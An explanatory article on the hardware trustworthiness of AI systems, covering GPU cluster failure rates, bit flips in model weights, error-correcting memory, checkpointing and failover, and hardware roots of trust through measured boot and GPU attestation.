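# Hardware trustworthiness and physical security of AI systems in operation

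## The hardware under an AI system and how it can fail

An AI system such as a chatbot or a program that reads medical scans is software that runs on chips, memory, cables, power supplies and cooling equipment. This hardware wears out, loses power and occasionally miscalculates, and people who can reach it can tamper with it. Hardware trustworthiness concerns whether users can depend on the equipment to keep running, calculate correctly and resist attack, and whether anyone can check that it does. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". By that definition, a server that works perfectly is not trustworthy if its owner cannot confirm that it does.

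Physical security deals with people who can touch the machine, its wiring or its building. It is separate from "physical-layer security", which is what radio engineers call techniques that protect wireless transmissions.

### Inside an AI server

NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, sells the DGX B300, a typical current machine for both training and running AI models. It weighs 168 kg and draws 14.5 kilowatts, most of which goes to eight accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. NVIDIA's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs); Google calls its own design a TPU.

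Each accelerator has its own memory, which holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Workstation cards use GDDR memory, in separate chips around the GPU. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card has 96 gigabytes of it and moves about 1.8 terabytes of data a second. Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, now in full production, has 288 gigabytes of HBM and moves 19.2 terabytes a second, roughly ten times the workstation card's rate.

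GDDR and HBM are both forms of DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away. In GDDR6, according to *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the memory controller sends a refresh command at least every 1.9 microseconds. Each command restores the charge in some of the rows of cells, so that every row is refreshed within 32 milliseconds. A cell that loses too much charge before its next refresh reads back as the wrong value.

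The accelerators sit inside a fairly ordinary computer. Two host processors run the operating system, prepare data and send work to the GPUs. An IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can access; without one, an attacker who controlled the GPU could read or overwrite the host's data. Network cards connect the server to other servers. Nearly all of these parts contain firmware, which is low-level software that starts and controls the device it is stored in.

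The server also contains a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). Operators use it to restart the server, update its firmware and read its logs remotely, even when the server is off. The BMC is separate enough to work when the server cannot boot. The DGX B300, for example, has twelve power supplies and needs six, though it will boot on three. With fewer than three, only the BMC is available.

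Operators increasingly buy whole racks instead of single servers. NVIDIA (2025) describes its DGX GB200 rack as one system of 72 GPUs in 18 trays, with nine more trays of switches for NVLink, the high-speed connection that lets the GPUs work as one. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts through eight power shelves, half of which can carry the load. Liquid runs through cold plates on the processors, fans cool everything else, and sensors detect leaks. One management network connects to the control interfaces of the compute trays, switches and power shelves, which makes the rack easier to manage but means that an intruder on that network could reach all of those interfaces.

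### What training and serving need

Training, the process that sets a model's weights, spreads a single calculation over thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. The GPUs exchange results after every step, so in the usual arrangement all of them have to be working for the run to continue. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experience at Meta, explains that if one GPU or server fails, training pauses while every machine goes back to the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and rebuilds its connections.

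Serving, also called inference, means answering users' requests with a finished model, and it needs far fewer machines per copy of the model than training does. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) notes that one GPU of the A100 generation can serve a model of about 20 billion weights. Serving needs speed most of all, and speed is usually limited by how fast the chip can read its memory. A language model first processes the whole prompt, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the weights. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion weights, which occupy 14 gigabytes. An A100 reads about 2,039 gigabytes a second, so each token for a single user takes at least about 7 milliseconds, however fast the arithmetic. Targets are tight,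 with one industry benchmark allowing 40 milliseconds per token, according to *Potential Applications of HBF in LLM Serving Systems* (2026).

An arithmetic error happens once, and may have no effect if the model still picks the same token. But because the model constantly rereads its weights, a wrong value in one of them, as Huang and colleagues point out, disturbs the calculation for as long as it stays there.

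### Faults, errors and failures

Computer hardware has been unreliable from the start. A report on the operation in 1947 of ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, recorded that "down times were long; error-free running periods were short" (quoted in *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance*, 2015). Engineers first responded by adding spare components. A common vocabulary for the problem came later, and *Trustworthy Integrated Circuits*, by Rama, Ayache and colleagues, credits much of it to Jean-Claude Laprie, who worked on it between 1985 and 1992.

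A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is the wrong service that users see. Many faults never lead to a failure. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) illustrates these terms with an AND gate, a circuit that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If a defect leaves the output stuck at 0, the gate has a fault, but its output is still correct when at least one input is 0. When both inputs are 1, the output is wrong, which is an error. This leads to a failure only if the system's decision depends on that output. In an AI server, the fault might be a weak memory cell, the error a wrong weight, and the failure a wrong answer shown to a user.

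The chain also continues from one system into the next, because one component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) calls this repeating pattern the "fundamental chain". For example, a power supply failure is a fault for the server, and if the server then fails, that is a fault for the training run.

Faults also differ in how long they last:

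- A transient fault comes and goes at random, typically when a charged particle strikes the chip, and leaves the hardware undamaged.
- An intermittent fault recurs at irregular intervals, and is often an early sign that the part is on its way out.
- A permanent fault, such as a short circuit, stays until someone replaces the part.

Intermittent faults are hard to diagnose because a technician who tests the part afterward may find nothing wrong. Laprie later widened the scheme to include intentional faults, such as malicious logic inserted into a design. The same terms therefore apply whether an attacker or a stray particle flips a bit.

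### What a trustworthy machine should have

ISO/IEC list more than a dozen characteristics of trustworthiness, five of which matter most for hardware. The table gives the ISO/IEC wording for each of the five and an example of an AI server that lacks it.

| Characteristic | ISO/IEC wording | A server falls short when |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions | a GPU stops partway through a six-week training run |
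| Availability | "property of being accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity" | a user sends a request and no working machine answers |
| Resilience | ability to "maintain its functions and structure" through internal and external change, and otherwise to "degrade gracefully" | the loss of one power supply halts everything |
| Integrity | for systems, "accuracy" and "completeness"; for data, no unauthorized alteration | a weight no longer has the value its owner stored |
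| Security | "resistance to intentional, unauthorized act(s)" meant to cause harm or damage | an intruder installs altered firmware through the BMC |

The definitions of integrity and security overlap. If a stray particle changes a weight, it damages the system's accuracy, which is an integrity problem but not a security problem because nobody intended it. If an attacker changes the same bit to the same value, it is both. The machine may show no sign of which happened.

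In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) identify failure, time and environment as the three elements of reliability. A claim that a chip is reliable means little without a period and a set of conditions, such as temperature and vibration. Hong and colleagues also thought that engineers already understood hardware reliability well, and that research on AI should concentrate on software. That is a fair judgement for the self-driving cars they mostly had in mind, but it fits large clusters less well. In a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 78% of the interruptions to hardware. GPU memory accounted for 22.9% of interruptions, and software bugs for 7.1%.

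### Why large fleets fail every few hours

As a number, availability is the share of time a system is working:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

The mean time between failures counts only running time. If a device fails once every 50,000 running hours, or nearly six years, and a repair takes five hours, its availability is 50,000 / 50,005, or 99.99%, which would satisfy most buyers.

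Failures are much more frequent in a training job that needs 16,000 devices running at once, even if each device averages 50,000 hours between failures. If the devices fail independently and at a constant rate, their failure rates add up, so the average time between failures for the whole group is 50,000 / 16,000, or about 3.1 hours. The chance that the group gets through a day without a failure is e^(−24/3.125), or about one in two thousand. If every failure stopped the job for five hours, availability would be 3.1 / 8.1, or 38%. With the same devices, a spare machine standing by and a restart in ten minutes would raise it to 95%.

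The figure of 50,000 hours is realistic. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. That is one interruption per about 50,700 GPU-hours. Hardware of all kinds, not just GPUs, caused 78% of the interruptions.

Larger clusters are interrupted more often. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that network links with a mean life of five years would still stop a job on 100,000 GPUs within half an hour. For a cluster of that size, Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures of all kinds at 18 minutes. Recovery took up to ten of those minutes, which left eight for training, an availability of 44%. On 32,000 GPUs, the same team recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At eight GPUs per server, that rate would give a 100,000-GPU cluster one failure about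 every 50 minutes, so the 18-minute interval implies that each machine was also failing more often.

Hardware failures disrupt serving less than training, because copies of a model can run side by side. If 16,000 GPUs sit in 2,000 servers, each with its own copy, a failure every three hours removes one two-thousandth of the capacity until someone repairs it. Repair can be slow, though. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed the vendor to fix them. A model that fills a 72-GPU rack is also more exposed than one that fits in a single server. If each GPU averages 50,000 hours between failures, such a rack would have a failure about once a month.

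All of this assumes that devices fail independently, which is only partly true. GPUs in a rack share power shelves and a cooling loop, and a fault in either can stop all 72 at once.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

A hardware failure is easy to notice when the hardware stops. Hardware can also keep running with an incorrect value, and the severity of the error depends on which bit is wrong.

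Many AI models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent E and seven give a fraction F, a whole number from 0 to 127. For ordinary values the weight is

± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

A weight of 0.5 has E = 126 and F = 0, since 2^(−1) × 1 = 0.5. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the first of those eight bits gives 11111110, which is 254, so the weight becomes 2^127.

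| Bit that flips | E | F | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 126 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 254 | 0 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | 62 | 0 | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 127 | 0 | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 126 | 64 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 126 | 1 | about 0.504 |

A change from 0.5 to 0.504 is unlikely to alter anything a user would notice. A weight of 1.7 × 10^38 is close to the largest number the format can hold, and it is so large that whatever the model adds to it makes almost no difference. The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, so flipping it makes any of those weights enormously larger. The older 16-bit format, float16, has only five exponent bits, and the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is still badly wrong but much less extreme. Bfloat16's longer exponent gives it a wide range but also makes its worst flip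 more severe.

### How memory repairs a flipped bit

The standard protection against flipped bits in memory is an error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra stored bits to detect or correct errors. The most common kind corrects single-bit errors and detects double-bit errors. It uses parity, meaning that each check bit makes the number of 1s in a group of bits even. The groups overlap so that the pattern of failed checks gives the position of a single flipped bit.

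A small version protects four data bits. It has seven positions, numbered 1 to 7, with check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7. Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. An eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even.

- **One flip.** Position 5 flips. Checks 1 and 4 break, and 1 + 4 = 5. The total is odd, as it should be after a single flip, so the memory flips position 5 back.
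- **Two flips.** Positions 5 and 6 flip. Checks 1 and 2 break, which points to position 3, but the total is even. A single flip cannot produce that combination, so the memory reports an error it cannot repair.
- **Three flips.** Positions 1, 3 and 5 flip. All three checks break, 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the total is odd. This looks exactly like a single flip at position 7. The memory "repairs" position 7, which was fine, and now four bits are wrong while every check passes.

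Real memory applies the same idea to longer blocks. On the workstation GPUs that Lin and colleagues studied, earlier analysis suggests two bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, an overhead of 6.25%. The GPU repairs a single flip without interrupting the program and adds one to a counter. After a double flip, a GPU of NVIDIA's Ampere generation aborts all the work it is running and stays unusable until a reset, after which a spare row of memory replaces the damaged one. ECC thus protects integrity partly by reducing availability. This is usually a good tradeoff, because an operator can see that a GPU has crashed but may never find out about a wrong weight.

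Errors can escape ECC even without an attacker. ECC protects stored bits but does not check the arithmetic that uses them, and Huang and colleagues note that not all GPUs or on-chip memories have full coverage. A miscalculation in an unprotected circuit can cause silent data corruption, which is a wrong result with no error signal.

No single mechanism makes a machine trustworthy, and specialists disagree about where to put the main effort. Some think that hardware will always fail and that the surrounding system must tolerate the failures. Others would base trust on the chip, which would prove its own identity, attest to the software it has started and prevent even the machine's operator from accessing its memory. A third group thinks organisations have to manage trust, from a chip's design through to its commercial use.

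## The view that hardware will fail and the system must absorb it

Fault-tolerance engineers and the operators of large clusters accept that parts will break because their systems have so many of them, and they judge a system by whether its users still get correct service on time. A training job on 100,000 GPUs that has a failure every 18 minutes must be able to survive failures, because no plausible improvement in the chips would eliminate them. For such a job to run for a month with a single interruption, each GPU would have to average 72 million hours, or more than 8,000 years, between failures.

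### From spare parts to dependability

Rama and colleagues trace how the use of spare components in the 1940s grew into a discipline. In 1965 the theories of redundancy came together under the name "failure tolerance", and in 1982 a conference session compared several proposals for a common vocabulary. Laprie's first definition of dependability, in 1985, covered essentially availability and reliability, and he later added safety and security.

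An international working group on dependability defines a system's dependability as the trustworthiness that allows "reliance to be justifiably placed on the service it delivers". This definition is about the service, so a server with a dead power supply and a few failed rows of memory can meet it, as long as its users notice nothing and its owner has good grounds to expect that to continue.

In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) want to extend this discipline to whole AI systems, with failure rates for models and data as well as machines. They separate reliability work before deployment, which prevents failures, from resilience work afterward, which recovers from them. They also point out that a model can get worse even on perfect hardware, because the data it receives drifts away from its training data.

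One practical advantage of the approach is that operators can check it by deliberately breaking something and timing the recovery. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures into dozens of training jobs to test whether their diagnostic tool would identify the right server. It did in 97.8% of cases, and in the rest it produced a short list that included the faulty server. This kind of check comes close to what ISO/IEC mean by "verifiable". Operators also need to know little about the cause of a failure, since moving a job to another machine works equally well whether a cable or a memory chip has failed.

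### Health checks before a job

Hardware failures are easiest to absorb when they are caught before they affect a job. Reflection, an AI developer, trained its Beam model on thousands of GPUs, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a routine for catching failures that is probably typical. Background checks run on every GPU server without disturbing its work. If a server fails a check, the scheduler stops sending it new jobs. A separate system then tries a reboot or a power cycle, or hands the machine to the vendor, and flags servers that fail the same check twice. A repaired server must pass a stress test of its GPUs, processor and network connections, lasting two to two and a half hours, before it returns to service.

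*SIGMA* (2025) gives some evidence that designing for hardware failure helps. On a cluster of 1,688 to 2,144 accelerators, engineers added checks before each job and automatic failure detection and recovery. The longest time a job ran before failing rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July. One lucky run can set a maximum, so this is a weak measure, but an increase is what one would expect if the changes worked.

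Predicting failures is harder than finding machines that have already gone wrong. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs managed with Lablup's software. Lablup's engineers searched 751 measurements, such as temperatures and network counters, for signs that preceded ten GPU failures. No single measurement stood out across the different kinds of failure, or even across two similar failures of the same server.

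### Checkpoints and Young's rule

A long training job therefore needs a way to keep its progress when a machine fails. The standard method is checkpoint and restart. At regular intervals, the job saves the model's weights, the state of the algorithm that updates them, and its place in the training data. After a failure, the scheduler finds a replacement machine and the job repeats the work done since the last save.

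Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes time on repeated work. Young's rule, also known as the Young/Daly model, gives the best compromise. Let δ be the time one checkpoint takes, M the mean time between failures and T the working time between checkpoints. The job spends about δ/T of its time saving. A failure strikes, on average, halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M. The share of time lost is therefore roughly

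δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−δ/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, which gives T = √(2δM)

If a checkpoint takes 1 minute and a failure occurs every 3.1 hours (186 minutes), as in the 16,000-GPU example, the best interval is T = √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. The job then loses 5.2% of its time to saving checkpoints and another 5.2% to repeating work, about 10% in all. These two losses are always equal at the best interval. If each restart takes ten minutes, restarts take another 5%.

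Missing the interval the rule recommends adds little to the loss. Saving every 39 minutes instead of every 19 would raise it only from 10% to 13%. The loss grows with the square root of the time each checkpoint takes, so a job has to write its checkpoints four times as fast to halve its losses.

Lablup applied the formula to real data. The cluster's training runs ended abnormally once every 56.2 hours on average, and a checkpoint took about 18 seconds, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The team was saving every 134 minutes, and so lost 2.2% of the time instead of 1.3%. In a later phase it saved every 82 minutes and came within 0.1 percentage points of the optimum. Reloading the model and data after a restart took 33 minutes on average, which used about another 1% of the time, so a faster restart would have saved as much time as a better interval.

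The method fails at the largest scale. With a failure every 18 minutes and checkpoints that take 1 minute to save, the rule gives an interval of 6 minutes between checkpoints and a loss of 33%, not counting restarts, which take up to ten minutes each. The formula also assumes that saving and restarting are short compared with the time between failures, which is not true here.

### Spare machines and replaceable replicas

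Keeping spare machines on standby can shorten a restart. Salpekar and colleagues explain that without spares, Meta's system returned every GPU to the company's cloud and requested a new set, which could take five minutes. Standby GPUs removed most of that delay but did not shorten the time the machines needed to reconnect to each other, which grew from 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs to about 200 seconds on 98,000.

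Spares also run out. The Lablup cluster had 63 servers for a job that needed exactly 60. Operators isolated machines they distrusted by giving them small, separate jobs, which used up the three spares. Once, staff replaced hardware without renewing the GPU licences, so the servers could not rejoin the pool and automatic restarts failed for hours.

Four of the twelve series of automatic restarts on that cluster got training going again. Most of the others failed because of software or network problems that a restart could not fix, and one failed 30 times in a row. When automation worked, the median downtime was 1.9 hours. When people restarted the job by hand, the median was 3.3 hours, and downtime could reach 53 hours if a failure came at a bad time. The comparison is only suggestive because it includes just four automatic successes.

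Meta's answer for 100,000 GPUs is to replace the broken part of the job while the rest keeps training. Salpekar and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The cluster holds 12 replicas of the model on 8,192 GPUs each. Every replica trains on different data, and after each step of about 20 seconds they exchange gradients, the corrections that each has computed for the weights.
2. When a GPU fails, the other replicas wait for a 60-second timeout, drop the affected replica from the exchange and carry on with 11.
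3. The failed replica gets a replacement machine, restarts, and copies the current model directly from the healthy replicas.
4. While it copies, the others train one more step. The returning replica contributes a gradient of zero to that step but receives the same combined update as everyone else, so all 12 end up identical.

The team estimated that this would raise the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. The calculation assumes that each failure causes a three-minute stall, followed by seven minutes with 11 of the 12 replicas working: (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%. It rests on one test, on about 98,000 H100 GPUs, in which the engineers deliberately killed a replica. Training stalled for about three minutes when the replica died and for another 100 seconds when it came back. The engineers traced 90 seconds of this to two software problems that they had since fixed, but they had not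 yet been able to repeat the test. With the stall they measured, the same formula gives about 72%.

Training with a missing replica might also produce a worse model, since some steps use less data. Experiments on 256 GPUs with much smaller models showed brief fluctuations but no lasting difference, even with three replicas missing at once. Nobody has run the comparison at full scale, where it would be very expensive.

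### Failover when serving users

Redundancy is simpler in serving, where copies of a model do not depend on each other. A load balancer regularly sends each copy test requests. If a copy stops responding, the load balancer sends that copy's traffic to the others while the operator restarts the failed copy on a healthy machine.

In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 855 days of operation of the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, which has 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs. Each GPU server was available 99.5% of the time, or down for about seven minutes a day. If two such servers fail independently and either can carry the whole load, both are down for 0.005² of the time, or about two seconds a day. For a large job that needs many servers at once, they projected that an operator would have to buy 5–20% more capacity than the job uses. Raising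 availability to 99.9% would cut the surplus to a quarter of that size.

Microsoft's experience suggests that hardware now causes a small share of serious outages in model serving. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified all 156 high-severity incidents on the company's model-serving platform from April to June 2025. Infrastructure caused 31 of them, about six of which came from faulty servers. The software that runs the models caused 94, mostly through timeouts and exhausted resources. All but six of the 156 incidents affected only one endpoint each, an endpoint being the address through which customers reach a model.

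The figures fit the view that a well-designed service absorbs its hardware failures, but they cannot show how many it absorbed, because failures that customers never noticed would not be on the list. Redundancy also has a limit, since a second copy running the same faulty software tends to fail in the same way. Rerouting traffic resolved just seven incidents and restarts resolved 14, while engineers had to write urgent fixes for 44. Recovery was often slow, and in May a quarter of the incidents took more than about 49 hours to resolve.

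Some training now also includes serving. In reinforcement learning, copies of a model generate answers, and a separate set of GPUs, the trainer, uses them to update the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a system that replaces a failed serving copy on healthy hardware while the trainer keeps running, but restarts the whole job if the trainer fails. Automation resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures in one such run.

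### Lockstep in cars and robots

A braking car cannot wait even one second for a restart. Chips for cars and industrial robots therefore often use lockstep, in which two processor cores execute the same instructions and a circuit compares their outputs. One core usually runs a few clock cycles behind, so that a voltage dip does not hit both at the same point in the program. If the outputs differ, the chip raises an alarm and the machine goes into a safe state, for example by slowing down or handing control to a backup.

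Running the same computation on two cores can reveal an error but not which core is right. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual hardware requirements as two copies to detect an error and three to correct it by majority vote. If each copy is right with probability r and the copies fail independently, the majority of three is right with probability 3r² − 2r³. For r = 0.99 that is about 0.9997, so errors fall from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000.

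Lockstep is the strongest tool in this tradition, because comparing the two cores' outputs catches errors that neither core would have reported. Most data centres don't use it because running everything twice would leave a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with the output of 50,000. It also does not protect against a design flaw that both cores share.

### What production fleets show

Operators have published enough logs to compare several training clusters. The table starts with Meta's 2024 Llama 3 log and adds newer ones. The fourth column divides total GPU time by the number of interruptions to account for differences in cluster size.

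| Cluster | Period | Interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, up to 16,384 H100 GPUs | 54 days | 419 | about 51,000 | Hardware 78% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | Not stated | 678 | about 83,000 | GPU memory 22.9%, devices on the server's internal PCIe bus 18.0%, communication timeouts 9.0% |
| 480 B200 GPUs in use (Lablup) | 1,294 hours of training in 2025 | 23 | about 27,000 | NVLink faults the largest identified group (5 of 17 logged failures) |
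| 6,144 GPUs of the B300 class (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | 21.9 days, less 1.7 for other uses | 103 | about 29,000 | Power faults, network cards, NVLink switches and software, among others |

The newer Blackwell-generation chips, the B200 and B300, appear to fail about twice as often as the H100s of 2024. The comparison is rough because Lablup's count includes runs that operators stopped themselves, and Reflection's includes crashes from expired login credentials. Failure rates for new hardware also tend to fall as operators remove bad units. At Meta, faulty GPU computation was once the top cause of interruptions but has dropped to fourth, partly because engineers now isolate malfunctioning GPUs aggressively.

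Operators disagree about which part is weakest. GPU memory leads Meta's list, and memory errors made up 38.9% of failures on more than 10,000 GPUs in ByteDance figures that Lablup reproduces. Cui and colleagues found that GPU memory on Delta was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU. This may be partly because they counted errors in system logs instead of interrupted jobs, and because Delta's GPUs were busy at most half the time.

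Cui and colleagues also argue, against this view, that the hardware has to get better, because programs could not handle most of the hardware errors on Delta by themselves. That is a fair point about individual programs, but it does not count against checkpoints and spare machines, which work outside the program and are designed for when it crashes.

The best evidence for the view is how much time operators have recovered on the hardware they already had. Dealing with failures took up 56% of the training time for OPT-175B, Meta's 2022 language model, according to a survey that *ReviveMoE* cites. Salpekar and colleagues report that on 32,000 GPUs, 95–97% of the time went into training. In the Beam run, useful steps took up 73% of the time until engineers relaunched the job with better alerts, more suitable checkpoint intervals and stricter hardware detection. The share was 92% for the last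 3.4 days.

In those shares, *Beam Model Technical Report* counts the slow period after each restart as useful time. The job in the Beam run took a median of 34 minutes after a restart to get back to 90% of its normal speed, and in 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully recovered. Counting the slow period, the job typically lost about an hour per restart, although the first new step came after less than ten minutes.

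### Faults that are random and announce themselves

All these methods assume that faults occur at random and are reported. Young's rule assumes a constant average failure rate, and the two-server calculation multiplies probabilities as if the servers failed independently.

In practice, hardware failures cluster. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which a server was left out of a large job, though often because operators distrusted them. This clustering helps operators, who can prevent many failures by removing a few bad machines. Failures with a shared cause are more dangerous. Several power events took down Reflection's entire fleet, and a spare on the same power supply doesn't help when that supply fails. How far this undermines the view depends on whether trust in the hardware has to include its power supply and building.

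Some faults also raise no error. In the Beam run, a bug in a communication library kept network card failures from registering as errors, so the job hung until a timer killed it. *Mycroft* (2025) treats such silent halts and slow hardware as the two typical problems of large training jobs. Slow hardware keeps working but delays every machine that waits for it. Slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to *MCCL*, and hardware faults can last much longer. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of large jobs had slow machines and finished about 35% late on average. Lablup's own operators found their slow machines only by noticing that some runs were slower than others.

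Unlike a slow machine, silent data corruption leaves no trace in the timings. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed six of the Llama 3 interruptions on it. If nobody notices the corruption, the job saves it in the next checkpoint and restores it after every restart, so it matters whether silent errors harm AI models. Deliberate faults break the assumptions that errors are random and that someone will notice them, because an attacker chooses which bits to flip and has every reason to avoid an alarm. Error-correcting memory is the first defence such an attacker meets, but engineers designed it for random errors.

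## The view that trust can be anchored in the chip

Checkpoints and spare machines protect a service from accidents, but they do little against an intruder who has altered a server's firmware and wants the server to keep working normally. Chip makers, cloud providers and many security engineers therefore want every machine to contain a hardware root of trust, a small protected component that everyone assumes works correctly and that all other checks depend on. The machine records what software it has started and signs the record with a key that stays inside the hardware. A customer can then check a rented server without relying on the operator's word.

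### Why the checks start in hardware

A program can only get information about its machine through the layers beneath it. A virus scanner, for example, relies on the operating system to read files, and the operating system relies on firmware to start the machine. An intruder who controls a lower layer can therefore hide from everything above it. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, give the example of LoJax, malware discovered in August 2018. It infected the firmware that starts the computer, so it survived reinstalling the operating system and ordinary virus scans missed it. In a cloud, removing such malware can mean rebuilding or replacing servers one at a time, which can take weeks.

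Firmware checks have to start from something an attacker cannot change, because an attacker who can rewrite the firmware can usually rewrite any scanner added to it. Bartock and colleagues favour starting from code that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the chip. They want as little of this code as possible, since users have to take all of it on trust, and they acknowledge that nobody can patch a bug in it.

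AI companies have partly commercial reasons to anchor trust in the chip. They have invested billions of dollars in their leading models, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) adds that customers cannot confirm that the model answering them is the one in their contract, or the one that went through safety evaluations. A signed record of what a server has loaded could help with both.

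Bartock and colleagues' report, NIST IR 8320, comes from the US standards agency NIST, but its authors include engineers from Intel, AMD, Arm, IBM and Cisco, which sell the technology. It states the view well but is not a neutral test of it. NIST's *Hardware Security* lists four companion reports, 8320A to 8320D, that describe prototypes for protecting software containers, setting rules for data access, managing machine identities and running confidential computing. NIST offers them as templates for others.

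### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages, each of which loads the next. In measured boot, each stage also calculates a hash of the next one before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. The process runs as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a piece of code that the manufacturer has fixed in read-only memory.
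2. This code hashes the main firmware, stores the result in a protected register, and only then runs the firmware.
3. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, and the boot loader for the operating system.
4. When someone asks for a report, a security chip signs the contents of the registers with its private key.

The registers usually belong to a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip attached to the server. Software cannot simply write a value into one of them. It can only extend the register, which mixes the new hash with what is already there:

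new value = hash(old value followed by the hash of the next stage)

Suppose an intruder replaces the boot loader. The firmware is still genuine, so it hashes the altered boot loader before running it, and the register has the wrong value before the intruder's code takes control. That code can extend the register further, but it would have to find an input that restores the expected value by trial and error, which takes about 2^256 attempts with a 256-bit hash. Restarting the machine clears the register but also runs the fixed code again.

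The method works only if an attacker cannot replace that first piece of code, because a replacement could record the hash of the genuine firmware and then run something else.

Measured boot records what software loads but does not stop bad software from running. Secure boot refuses to run any code that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Ruiloba Portilla points out that the two need different keys. Secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, while signed reports of measured boot's record need a private key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts that key can forge them.

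Neither method repairs damaged firmware. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018) addresses repair, for both manufacturers and their customers. It recommends protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting those that happen anyway, and recovering quickly and securely, for example by restoring an earlier trusted version. The assumption that protection will sometimes fail brings this view closer to that of the fault-tolerance engineers.

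The guidelines cover management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and GPUs as well as the main processor, according to *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, an outline by the firmware company AMI. TechTarget notes that one machine may need several independent roots of trust because its parts come from different makers. An AI server with eight GPUs, several network cards and a management controller therefore has many places where a check could be missing.

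### How a customer checks a cloud GPU

Attestation uses the same ideas to let a customer check a machine remotely. Suppose a company wants to run a secret model on a rented GPU. It uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer on the cloud operator's server, and the server's processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory. A program inside the virtual machine, called the verifier, checks the GPU.

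NVIDIA has published few details of its side of this process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it for the H100 by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers and watching what passed between them and the chip. A small security processor on the GPU starts first, and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the processor that manages the rest of the chip. That second processor then agrees on a shared secret with the driver in the virtual machine, and the two derive 44 encryption keys from it for different channels. After that, the attestation can begin:

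1. The verifier generates a random number and sends it to the GPU, which has to include it in its signed report. Without this challenge, an operator could record a good report, tamper with the machine and replay the old report.
2. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, each vouched for by the next. The chain starts with the key that signs the report, continues with an identity key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture, and ends at NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, in case a compromised driver supplies a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
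3. The GPU sends its report, which has 64 records containing hashes of such things as firmware and settings. The verifier checks the signature and the random number.
4. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of correct hashes for that driver and firmware version, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.
5. If everything matches, the customer's key service sends the key that decrypts the weights. It can encrypt this key so that only the attested virtual machine can open it, using a public key that the virtual machine generated and included in its own report.

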